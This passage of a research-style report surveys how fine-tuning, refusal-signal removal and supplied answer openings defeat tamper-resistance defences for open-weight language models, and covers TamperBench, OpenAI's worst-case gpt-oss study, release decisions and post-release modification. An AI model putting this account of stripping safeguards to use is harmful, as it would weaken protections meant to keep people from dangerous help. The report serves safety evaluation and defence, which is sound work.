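Repeating the attacks was enough to break both defences. Qi and colleagues ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, with the examples in a different random order each time. Some runs failed, as Tamirisa and colleagues had reported, but an attacker needs only one to succeed. For all three attacks, the best run raised the biology score from about 25% to more than 60%, close to the undefended model's score. On RepNoise, the best of five runs often did about as much damage as the same attack on an unprotected model.

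Small changes to the attack made it succeed more reliably. Even without an attack, the score of a model protected by an early version of TAR rose from chance to above 45% when the researchers put the same questions in a different format and read the model's full answers. The next version of TAR fixed this but made the model oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

In their most revealing test, they fine-tuned the protected models on unrelated subjects, which shouldn't bring back knowledge that a model has lost. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored harmful answers in the RepNoise model. The TAR model recovered much of its weapons-related biology knowledge after training on material that TAR's designers had wanted it to remember. Both methods had evidently hidden the knowledge without removing it from the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data passed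 the equivalent test.

The TAR paper originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later version, which cites the durability study, claims hundreds.

### Attacks that need no further training

TAR and SEAM are both designed to defend a model against attackers who fine-tune it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested them against attacks that don't involve fine-tuning. They trained their own TAR and SEAM models, then removed the internal signal for refusal, supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, or did both.

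Attack success rates on the defended models rose from mostly under 10% to between 16% and 96% across several model sizes and three benchmarks. The table gives the range over the three benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model when the researchers only edited out the refusal signal.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 5% to 13% | 85% to 97% |
| SEAM | 0% to 2% | 73% to 96% |
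| TAR | 4% to 29% | 26% to 62% |

SEAM gave almost no protection. TAR did better, but its figures warrant caution. Its rate on one benchmark was already 29% before any attack, and the paper reports two conflicting rates for the same benchmark after the attack, 33% in one place and 77% in another.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the edit, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions on each request and counted a success if any of them worked, whereas the "before" figures come from one try. When they chose a single version in advance, the success rates were 8% to 84% for SEAM and 6% to 40% for TAR, depending on the benchmark. With ten versions, the rate for SEAM was back up to between 70% and 96%. The main conclusion therefore holds, since a real attacker can easily make ten attempts.

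TAR and SEAM also lowered scores on a broad exam in these tests. The ordinary model scored 68.0%, SEAM 63.0% and TAR 47.4%. SEAM's five-point loss is much larger than Wang and colleagues reported, perhaps because Kuo and colleagues used different models and training data.

Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) is a partial remedy that applies TAR's idea to a different attack, the removal of a model's refusal signal. Each training step simulates this removal and adjusts the model so that harmful answers become less likely even without the signal. Developers can use ART alone or add it to another defence. On a small Gemma model, it considerably reduced the attack's success.

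| Model | Without ART | With ART |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 93% | 49% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% |

With ART, the ordinary model refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none, while the TAR model became less likely to refuse them. On the larger Llama model, ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning. TAR and ART together had the best overall result, with attack success rates of 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for the edit, compared with 77% and 99% for the ordinary model. That is real progress, but the safeguards still do little to hinder an attacker who uses the edit.

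*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, supports the main finding with different models. It tested an ordinary open-weight model, a small model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining, and a model with a self-destructive safeguard. Combining hostile instructions with a supplied opening substantially increased harmful answers without any training, as did removing the refusal signal. The results for the model with safety pretraining suggest that changes to pretraining aren't enough when the aim is to make a model behave well rather than to keep it from learning certain information.

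### What a developer can fairly claim

Qi and colleagues compare these safeguards to safes. Under one American standard, a safe earns its rating if an expert with a limited set of common tools can't open it within 15 minutes. The rating doesn't mean that the safe is unbreakable. A developer could describe a model in the same way, by stating which kinds of modification its testers tried, how much training they did, how much money they spent, and how often they repeated each attack.

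The developer should report the worst result as well as the average. If 27 attacks leave a model scoring 25%, the same as guessing, and one restores its score to 65%, the average is about 26%. That looks like nearly complete protection, but an attacker will use the attack that works. In the original tests of TAR on biology, 20 of the 28 attacks were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset, so the number of attacks was a poor measure of their variety.

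A developer who uses TAR can claim that it makes some fine-tuning attacks on dangerous knowledge less reliable, but not that it removes the knowledge. TAR also noticeably reduces the model's general ability. Even Tamirisa and colleagues' own results give only weak support for using it to protect refusals.

A developer who uses SEAM can say that strong fine-tuning attacks ruined small models that used it in tests by SEAM's designers, and that it may protect customers who fine-tune on partly harmful data. However, in Kuo and colleagues' tests on the larger Llama model, fine-tuning attacks worked 73% of the time against SEAM and 77% against ordinary refusal training. The developer would therefore need to repeat the test on its own model before making these claims. SEAM doesn't support any claims about attackers who edit the model without training it.

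Circuit breaking and similar methods are reasonable to add for people who use the model unmodified. They can also limit what a filtered model does with dangerous text in its prompt. The developer should expect them to fail after a small amount of fine-tuning, even the harmless kind that many customers will do.

Filtering supports the strongest claim, if the claim is specific. A developer could say that its model lacks a described body of knowledge and that a stated amount of training on the subject didn't restore it. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that although several leading companies mentioned filtering their pretraining data, none explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, still list resistance to tampering as an unsolved problem. For harms that need no rare knowledge,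 such as fraud and harassment, a developer has no good grounds to promise that its model will keep refusing once someone tries to change it.

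## Testing the model as others could modify it

No safeguard described so far withstands every kind of tampering. Before release, a developer can therefore remove the refusals from a private copy of the model, as an attacker might, and measure how often the copy gives forbidden help and how good that help is.

In its gpt-oss model card, OpenAI argued that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify a model, including fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of worst-case assessment, but says it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Such tests are still rare. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for misuse before release.

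### How strong an attacker to assume

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint project of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. It distinguishes four kinds of attacker. The last column of the table suggests a test for each.

| Attacker | Skill and resources | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Uses existing software and published jailbreaks, doesn't change the weights | Jailbreaks against the as-shipped model |
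| Skilled developer | Has one machine and public methods for modifying models | Cheap tampering, repeated many times |
| Professional team | Can retrain the whole model and build agents with it | Longer training, plus tools such as a web browser |
| Well-resourced actor | Has money, data and computing power comparable to a developer's | The developer's own best training methods and specialist data |

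*International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to remove safeguards. But those users can download a copy that a professional team has already modified. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do.

An attacker with strong technical skills may lack knowledge of the subject. A software company, for example, might remove a model's refusals in an afternoon but have nobody who can tell whether its answers about virology are correct. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists six attributes of an attacker: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He wants developers to write these down before testing, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. Readers can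 then tell which attackers a reassuring result applies to.

The person who modifies a model may not be the person who uses it. In a test for biological weapons risk, evaluators might assume the modifier has expert skill and a large budget, then assess how much the modified model would help a novice.

Any limit a test puts on the attacker's effort can make a defence look better than it is. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences on four open-weight models by running the same harmful training for longer. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. According to Casper and colleagues, even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

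Attackers can also try again after a failure. If one attempt at tampering costs $50 and works 10% of the time, 40 independent attempts cost $2,000 and have a 98.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

An attacker's budget is better measured in money than in training steps or single attempts. A developer could report what its testers achieved with, say, $100, $10,000 and $1 million. But Casper and colleagues consider exhaustive testing too expensive, and nobody yet knows which attacks a test needs to include.

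### The modified model has to keep working

Harmful training can make a model comply with every request while ruining its answers. *TamperBench*, the benchmark for tamper-resistant safeguards, therefore accepts an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its previous score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For example, a model that scored 50% before the attack must score at least 45% afterwards.

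This limit excludes some models that only seem dangerous. When the researchers ignored it and looked only for the most harmful answers, Qwen3-8B's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. Raising the permitted loss from 10% to 20% noticeably raised some models' harmfulness scores, so a developer should state the limit along with the result.

The general test also has to resemble what an attacker would use the model for. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning away refusals hardly changed models' scores on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. But their scores on written answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with larger models losing less. Editing out the refusals directly had little effect on either score. A developer who used only multiple-choice questions would have missed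 the damage from fine-tuning.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

*TamperBench* covers 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, including five with added defences. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each: two kinds of fine-tuning on harmless data, six on harmful data, and one attack on the model's internal activations. They tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model, or about 7,500 in all, and kept the most harmful result that stayed within the 10% limit.

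Every model's worst-case StrongREJECT score, which measures harmfulness from 0 to 1, was above 0.74. Among undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90.

The table compares three versions of Llama 3 8B. CRL is a development of circuit breaking, and TAR trains a model against simulated tampering.

| Version | General score before tampering | Worst-case harmfulness |
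|---|---|---|
| No added defence | About 0.45 | 0.88 |
| CRL | About 0.45 | 0.87 |
| TAR | About 0.18 | 0.76 |

TAR had the lowest worst-case harmfulness of the three, but it cut the model's general score by more than half. About eight percentage points of that loss came from failing to follow the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score, so a tampered TAR model only had to stay above about 0.16. An attacker would get a much less capable assistant from the TAR model than from the ordinary Llama.

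The researchers also applied seven defences to three models. None reliably resisted all the attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' general scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, but average harmfulness after malicious tampering was at least 0.70.

The result depended heavily on the strength of the attack the researchers assumed. A defence called Booster, once the researchers had tuned it, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack that used little training and mostly harmless data. Every harmfulness score in that comparison was at least 0.82 under the full-strength version of the attack. Booster might therefore help a customer whose training data contains a few bad examples, but it offers little protection against someone trying to remove the model's refusals.

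Preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so the problem isn't confined to small models. The benchmark has other limits. The researchers tested defences that make models refuse, but not filtering that keeps knowledge out, and they used only 560 questions to check general ability. For a model that scores 45%, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way, nearly as large as the permitted loss of 4.5 points. Asking the same questions before and after tampering cancels some of this error.

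A more important limitation of StrongREJECT here is that a model can score 0.9 by giving specific and convincing answers to harmful requests, even if its instructions for making a weapon wouldn't work.

### Compliance, ability or both

The developer can choose what to measure according to the harm. Most current chat models can write a convincing scam letter or abusive message, so for fraud and harassment the main measure is how often the model complies. After tampering, many models will comply with requests about biological weapons, but few may be able to give useful help, so the developer needs to measure how capable the model is.

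Testers should still check first that the model complies with requests, because any remaining refusals can hide its ability. They can get around refusals by asking technical questions that aren't openly dangerous, or by measuring the probability the model gives each possible answer. Dombrowski and colleagues did both, so they could record an answer even when the model's most likely response was a refusal.

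They then combined ability and compliance in a single measure:

$$\text{effective dangerous ability}=\text{accuracy}\times\text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it answers. The safety gap is how much the product of accuracy and compliance rises when someone removes the model's safeguards.

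Suppose that two models each comply with 5% of dangerous requests as shipped and 95% after tampering, and that tampering doesn't change their accuracy.

| | Accuracy | As shipped | After tampering | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 0.7 | 0.035 | 0.665 | 0.63 |
| Weaker model | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.285 | 0.27 |

The models differ by 0.02 as shipped, when both look safe, and by 0.38 after tampering. Compliance is the same for both, so the whole difference comes from accuracy.

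The numbers overstate how dangerous the weaker model is, because guessing alone scores 25% on WMDP. Subtracting 0.25 from the accuracy and dividing by 0.75 corrects for this, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The stronger model's accuracy becomes 0.6 and the weaker one's about 0.07. After tampering, their effective dangerous abilities are 0.57 and 0.06, a ninefold difference, compared with a little over twofold without the correction.

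Multiplying the two rates also assumes that a model is just as accurate on the requests it answers as on those it refuses. This could be badly wrong for the model as shipped. If it complies with 5% of requests and could answer 70% of all requests correctly if it never refused, the share it actually answers correctly could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. The assumption matters little after tampering raises compliance to 95%, because that share must then be between 65% and 70%.

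### The safety gap grows with model size

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters before and after tampering. As shipped, most complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, but tampering raised compliance to as much as 95%. Accuracy on biology questions increased with size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

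If compliance rose from 5% to 95% at every size, the gap would grow from about 0.50 to 0.77:

$$0.55\times(0.95-0.05)\approx 0.50,\qquad 0.85\times(0.95-0.05)\approx 0.77$$

Effective dangerous ability stayed below 0.05 in most of the as-shipped models, regardless of size. One 70-billion-parameter model was an exception because it complied more often to begin with. A developer who tested only as-shipped models could therefore train a much larger one and see almost no change in measured risk. Tse and colleagues recommend estimating the safety gap before training, when the developer can still choose a different size.

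The same pattern appeared in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, but two families aren't enough to establish a general rule. The measure is also only a rough proxy for danger, because it takes accuracy from fairly harmless questions and a model may do worse on openly dangerous ones. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred to use realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, but they knew of no such collection and thought publishing one could be a security risk.

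### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger gpt-oss model more dangerous. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a similar model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods.

The researchers studied biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's framework, because they thought the model was far from dangerous there. In one version, they only removed the refusals. They trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks, and let the biology version search the web.

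Four main tests compared the biology model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a leading hosted OpenAI model at the time, whose refusals had been removed.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that textbooks often omit | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
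| Long answers about making biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |

SecureBio ran four more tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five percentage points better than a DeepSeek model that could search the web.

These comparisons probably exaggerate how much gpt-oss added to the risk, because Wallace and colleagues didn't train the other open-weight models for misuse. When they tested gpt-oss without extra training or web search, another open-weight model scored as well or nearly as well on most tests. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance what was already possible.

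The cyber model gained much less from its training. The researchers trained it on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on harder, professional-level ones. Its score rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. It also tried to attack five simulated networks, but neither it nor o3 succeeded without hints. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any cyber test.

Removing refusals couldn't help on these tests because the original model had never refused the tasks. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, which had little to do with hacking. Other ways of improving its performance added at most four percentage points.

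OpenAI judged the modified model to be below the High threshold in biology and cybersecurity, partly because it generally did worse than o3, which the company had also placed below High. But o3 was close to the threshold in biology, which suggests the safety margin there was small. The margin in cybersecurity was wider at the time, though newer open-weight models such as Kimi K3 are considerably better at cyberattacks.

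### What outside reviewers could check

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the study's methods before the release. It first examined an early draft, details of the training data, and results from a similar experiment on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

Some led to improvements. OpenAI corrected a version of the laboratory-protocol test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. It also trained the biology model further to find errors in protocols, the skill on which the model was furthest behind human experts. This made the later result more informative, because the model still fell short after the extra training.

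OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR counts eight. The most serious disagreement is about the High threshold. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it chose them. So outsiders can see how gpt-oss compared with o3, but not how far either was from High.

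The review also had a narrow scope. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether to publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but it removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

Attackers with larger budgets were outside the review's scope too. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the improved weights. Even if the start-up has no harmful purpose, an attacker could start from its model and spend much less money. To cover this case, a developer has to consider what legitimate companies might add to its model as well as what attackers could afford.

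### When ability decides

The results so far suggest that if tampering makes every model highly compliant, compliance no longer distinguishes a safe release from an unsafe one. The product of accuracy and compliance is then close to accuracy alone. Two models might have attack success rates of 0.1% and 10% as shipped, but after tampering the less capable one is safer, regardless of which rate it started with.

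This holds only for harms that require scarce ability, so it is of little use for judging fraud or harassment. Tampered models also differ in how much they comply. Practical differences can matter too. Wallace and colleagues mention how easily people can run or fine-tune a model and how often it makes things up. Someone with one computer may be unable to run a very large model but could still use a copy hosted by somebody else.

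The harder problem is that testers may underestimate what a model can do. Zhang quotes machine-learning researcher David Krueger's warning that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Testers who find nothing dangerous may not have found the right method. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a little fine-tuning, combined with more reasoning before each answer, raised models' performance well above what was advertised.

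Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they too may have underestimated what gpt-oss could be modified to do. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps. For instance, it included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used simple tools and didn't try adding back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

They checked whether repeated attempts would help, and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional hacking puzzles. That might be feasible for an attacker using a private computer to search public code for flaws, but someone attacking a live network would risk detection long before making that many attempts.

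Tools can also improve after release, even if the weights don't change. Most of the biology model's gains came from removing refusals and adding web search, so a better search tool might raise its performance again. Better surrounding software might also partly correct the cyber model's poor time management and trouble with tools. Wallace and colleagues cite studies in which dividing a task among several agents improved results. A low score in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about what attackers could do with the same weights in 2027.

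The developer needs a safety margin to allow for better tools in the future. Suppose it considers a score of 0.60 on some test too dangerous, and two modified models score 0.30 and 0.55. If better tools later add 0.10 to each score, the first model reaches 0.40, still well below the limit, but the second reaches 0.65 and exceeds it. The developer can therefore infer safety from a lack of ability much more confidently for the first model. Nobody can say exactly how large the margin should be, because it depends on tools that don't exist yet.

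Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests whenever the developer materially changes the training data, the training method or the model's ability to use tools. OpenAI decided not to repeat its worst-case study for gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of gpt-oss that it later fine-tuned to classify content. It reasoned that the original study still applied because the fine-tuning added no biological or cybersecurity data. This is a sensible argument about the effects of the new training, but it leaves open whether attackers had found better ways to use the models' existing capabilities.

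## Deciding whether to publish, and what can be done afterwards

The developer now has two results: the attack success rate (ASR) of the model as shipped, and how capable a private copy is after the developer's testers have modified it for misuse. A good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other.

### Three models

Suppose a developer accepts an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 1% on requests about biological weapons and considers a score of 0.60 on a test of laboratory knowledge too dangerous.

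| Model | ASR as shipped | Score after modification | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4% | 0.30 | Publish |
| B | 0.4% | 0.70 | Keep these weights private |
| C | 9% | 0.30 | Train refusals further, then publish |

Model A is far enough below the limit that better tools are unlikely to make it dangerous soon.

Model B has the same attack success rate (ASR) as Model A, so a developer who tested only refusals would publish both. Another month of refusal training might cut B's ASR to 0.04% but would leave the score after modification at about 0.70.

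Model C often complies but lacks the biology knowledge to help much. Its weak refusals are still worth fixing because they may extend to subjects such as self-harm, where an answer can do damage without any expertise behind it. Refusal training takes little compute compared with pretraining, so the developer has no good reason to skip it.

For fraud and harassment, which require no rare skills, it makes more sense to consider how much one more model would add to the many that people can already download. The model's score after modification is of little use for these categories.

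### What to do with a model that is too capable

The developer of model B has several options besides publishing it and hoping for the best.

| Option | Effect on what an attacker could do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More refusal training | Almost none | More over-refusal |
| Filtering the data and pretraining again | Large for rare knowledge, small for fraud or harassment | The cost of a second pretraining run |
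| Publishing a smaller model | Moderate to large | Less useful to everyone |
| Staged access | Large while the weights stay private | Ends with the same decision |
| Withholding the weights | Large until someone publishes a similar model | Users lose the benefits of open weights |

Filtering has the best evidence behind it, but applying it to a finished model is expensive. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may learn that a filter failed only at the end of a long training run, and then have to start again. Filtering worked on small models in *Deep Ignorance*, but Casper and colleagues cite the gpt-oss study as a case where it was ineffective. In *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report republished in The Irish Times, Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago says a filtered model might be too "naive" to notice when someone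 is using it maliciously.

Publishing a smaller model is cheaper if the developer already has one, and smaller models tend to know less about dangerous subjects, as the tests of Llama 3 showed. A developer can publish a weaker model and host the stronger one. OpenAI did something like this in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, which it only hosts. On an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the larger gpt-oss model scores about 141 and GPT-5 scores 150.

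Staged access lets a developer watch how people use a model before it publishes the weights, which can't be undone. The developer might start with a small group of testers, then open the hosted model to the public, then let customers fine-tune it on the developer's own servers. A company would normally block harmful training data at that last stage, but Casper and colleagues note that a developer preparing to publish the weights would typically not want to, because it needs to see realistic misuse.

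A developer can also share only part of a model by putting some layers on the user's machine and keeping the rest on its own server. The two machines have to communicate for every token, which is slow, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. The developer could instead publish the weights in encrypted form. According to Casper and colleagues, current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but the larger gpt-oss model has more than a thousand times as many.

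Giving the full weights to a vetted group is riskier than it sounds. If 1,000 recipients each have an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

Withholding the weights has drawbacks too. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed outsiders to do safety research on a model close to the best available, which is much harder with a hosted model. The protection that withholding gives may also be brief. *Beyond the Binary* observes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

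### Marginal risk

This last point is the basis of the marginal-risk argument. In its simplest form,

$$\text{marginal risk}=\text{expected harm with the release}-\text{expected harm without it}$$

If attackers can already download a model that scores 0.55 after modification, withholding a new one that scores 0.57 would deprive legitimate users of all its benefits, while attackers would lose only the 0.02 difference. For the same reason, the ability to write scam letters shouldn't block a release.

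A developer that modifies only its own model for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then compares it with other models will overstate the risk it adds. Counting hosted models as already available understates that risk, because their developers still control access. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with hosted ones.

The main objection to judging models by marginal risk is that the baseline keeps rising. Suppose every developer follows a rule against adding more than 0.03 to the best published score. If the baseline starts at 0.30 and each new model uses the full allowance, ten releases take it to 0.60, the level that the developer in the earlier example considered too dangerous. Each developer has correctly reported a small marginal risk, but nobody has decided that the total increase was acceptable.

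A developer can prevent this by adding a fixed limit. If the limit is 0.60 and the safety margin is 0.10, no model above 0.50 qualifies. Six releases would bring the baseline to 0.48, and the seventh, at 0.51, would not qualify.

Defenders of the marginal-risk argument can reply that if one company holds back the seventh model, a competitor will publish its own a few months later. That may well be true, but a few months can still give software companies time to find and repair flaws. The delay helps much less against a new biological threat, because preparing a defence can take years.

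### How long a finding of low ability lasts

The usual delay between hosted and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how much time there is. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best hosted ones since January. The average gap on its index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's hosted Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5.

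UK AISI published its first comparison for cyberattacks in July 2026. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February on narrow tasks, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. That puts it four to seven months behind, compared with the six to ten months UK AISI had measured in earlier internal tests. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest hosted American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap for cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 the leading open-weight model.

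According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the general gap between open-weight and hosted models had widened slightly since October 2025, so these figures don't show that open-weight models are steadily catching up. But even if the gap stayed constant, open-weight models would keep improving as fast as hosted ones.

A 2025 finding that open-weight models had little dangerous ability therefore goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's worst-case study compared gpt-oss with o3, which scores 147.3 on Epoch AI's index, well above gpt-oss. Less than nine months after the gpt-oss release, Kimi K2.6 scored about four points higher than o3. The index measures general ability rather than skill in biology, and the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap, so this doesn't prove that Kimi K2.6 is more dangerous than o3. But it does mean the gpt-oss result isn't a reliable basis for judging newer open-weight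 models.

The delay also gives developers a warning. UK AISI reports that in April 2026 two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber capability it had ever seen. If the gap stays at four to seven months, open-weight models should reach that level between August and November 2026. A company planning to publish weights in that period should expect its model to be much better at cyberattacks than its previous one, and test it accordingly.

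### What the EU and developers' own policies ask for

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps developers comply with the AI Act. *Beyond the Binary*, published in July 2025, the same month as the final Code, summarises what the Code means for open weights. Developers of both hosted and open-weight models should adopt core safety measures before release. Because developers can hardly monitor open weights afterwards, the Code encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling later users about the risks. For a model with ordinary refusal training, developers should also warn businesses that fine-tuning the model may weaken its refusals.

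Companies' release policies, like those of OpenAI and Reflection AI, mostly depend on how capable the model is. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company doesn't publish a model it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. For open weights, a sufficient mitigation would have to keep working after someone modifies the model, and few safeguards do.

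The companies also decide whether they have followed their own rules. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta released its most advanced models in 2025 without publishing an assessment under its framework, which didn't commit it to publish one. The French company Mistral had published a framework for moderating what users type, but without further capability testing. Meta has since adopted a newer framework.

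Casper and colleagues checked what developers reported about safeguards relevant to open weights. They read the documentation for the most popular model released in 2025 by each of the ten organisations with the most model downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

| Safeguard | Models whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
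| Testing a modified copy | 1 of 10 |
| Training to resist modification | 0 of 10 |
| Staged access | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace the model and its descendants | 0 of 10 |

Of the ten sets of documents, only the one for gpt-oss reported tests of a modified copy, so a customer reading the other nine would have learned nothing about how those models behave after someone changes them. The figure for data is less impressive than it looks, because some of the documents it counts described the examples used in safety training, not the filtering of pretraining text. A developer may also have used a safeguard without mentioning it. Casper and colleagues think companies have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open weights, and a company that reports an alarming result may lose customers to one that never ran the test.

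### After release

People modify popular models quickly. The Financial Times removed the refusals from a Llama model in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The maker of a tool for removing refusals told the newspaper that he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A developer who discovers a problem the next day is therefore too late to prevent such modifications.

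Counts of modified models vary with what people count. In 2026, NPR found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their uploaders had labelled as having refusals edited out, up from about 600 in 2024, WXXI News reported. The same program-maker told the Financial Times that people had used his software to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. The two sets of models probably overlap, so adding the counts together would be wrong. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, an earlier and more systematic study, examined 8,608 model repositories from Hugging Face to see how people alter and share models.

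None of these figures measures harm, because one person can download a model many times and many users have innocent reasons. Security researchers use models without refusals, and police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. NPR also found a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used such a model to research a bombing, and members of a cybercrime forum discussing scam calls. Nobody knows how common such cases are, because the models run on private computers. The evidence is firmer for images, where Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

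Google told the Financial Times that editing out refusals is a known problem for all open models and that it tests its models rigorously before launch. After releasing the weights, a developer can try to enforce its licence, but this is difficult. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. A developer can also hide an identifying watermark in a model, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary fine-tuning or compression can make current watermarks undetectable.

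Websites that host models have more control than developers, at least over their own copies. Hugging Face's rules, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), prohibit content that attempts to generate malicious code and require uploaders to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people will use a model to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The site hosts thousands of models openly labelled as having had their refusals removed, which suggests that Hugging Face doesn't treat the removal as a violation in itself. That is understandable, given the legitimate uses, but it means the site has to judge each model by its purpose, which an uploader can easily leave unstated.

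Hugging Face removes some models, but its enforcement has been uneven. It took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 for violating its content policy, according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when the publication sent the company the addresses of models for making sexual deepfakes, Hugging Face deleted only some of them.

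Scale is part of the difficulty, since the site holds more than three million models. Casper and colleagues estimate that working out which models descend from which would take millions of comparisons with current methods, and that testing each model for harmful behaviour would take far more resources. Removal can also encourage people to save copies. Qazinform reports that bloggers were urging users to download their favourite models while they still could, mainly because Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, though one publication also pointed to the GLM-5.3 removal.

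A host can do much more about models that people use through its website. Hugging Face offers free demonstrations that run in a browser, and AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* found almost no safeguards on them in July 2026. The host could filter requests and answers in these demonstrations, much as the developer of a hosted model does. Determined users would download the model instead, but many casual users wouldn't bother.

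Websites that host code also have to decide whether to allow programs that remove refusals. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content directly supporting unlawful attacks, but allows code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers.

### The July 2026 letter and its critics

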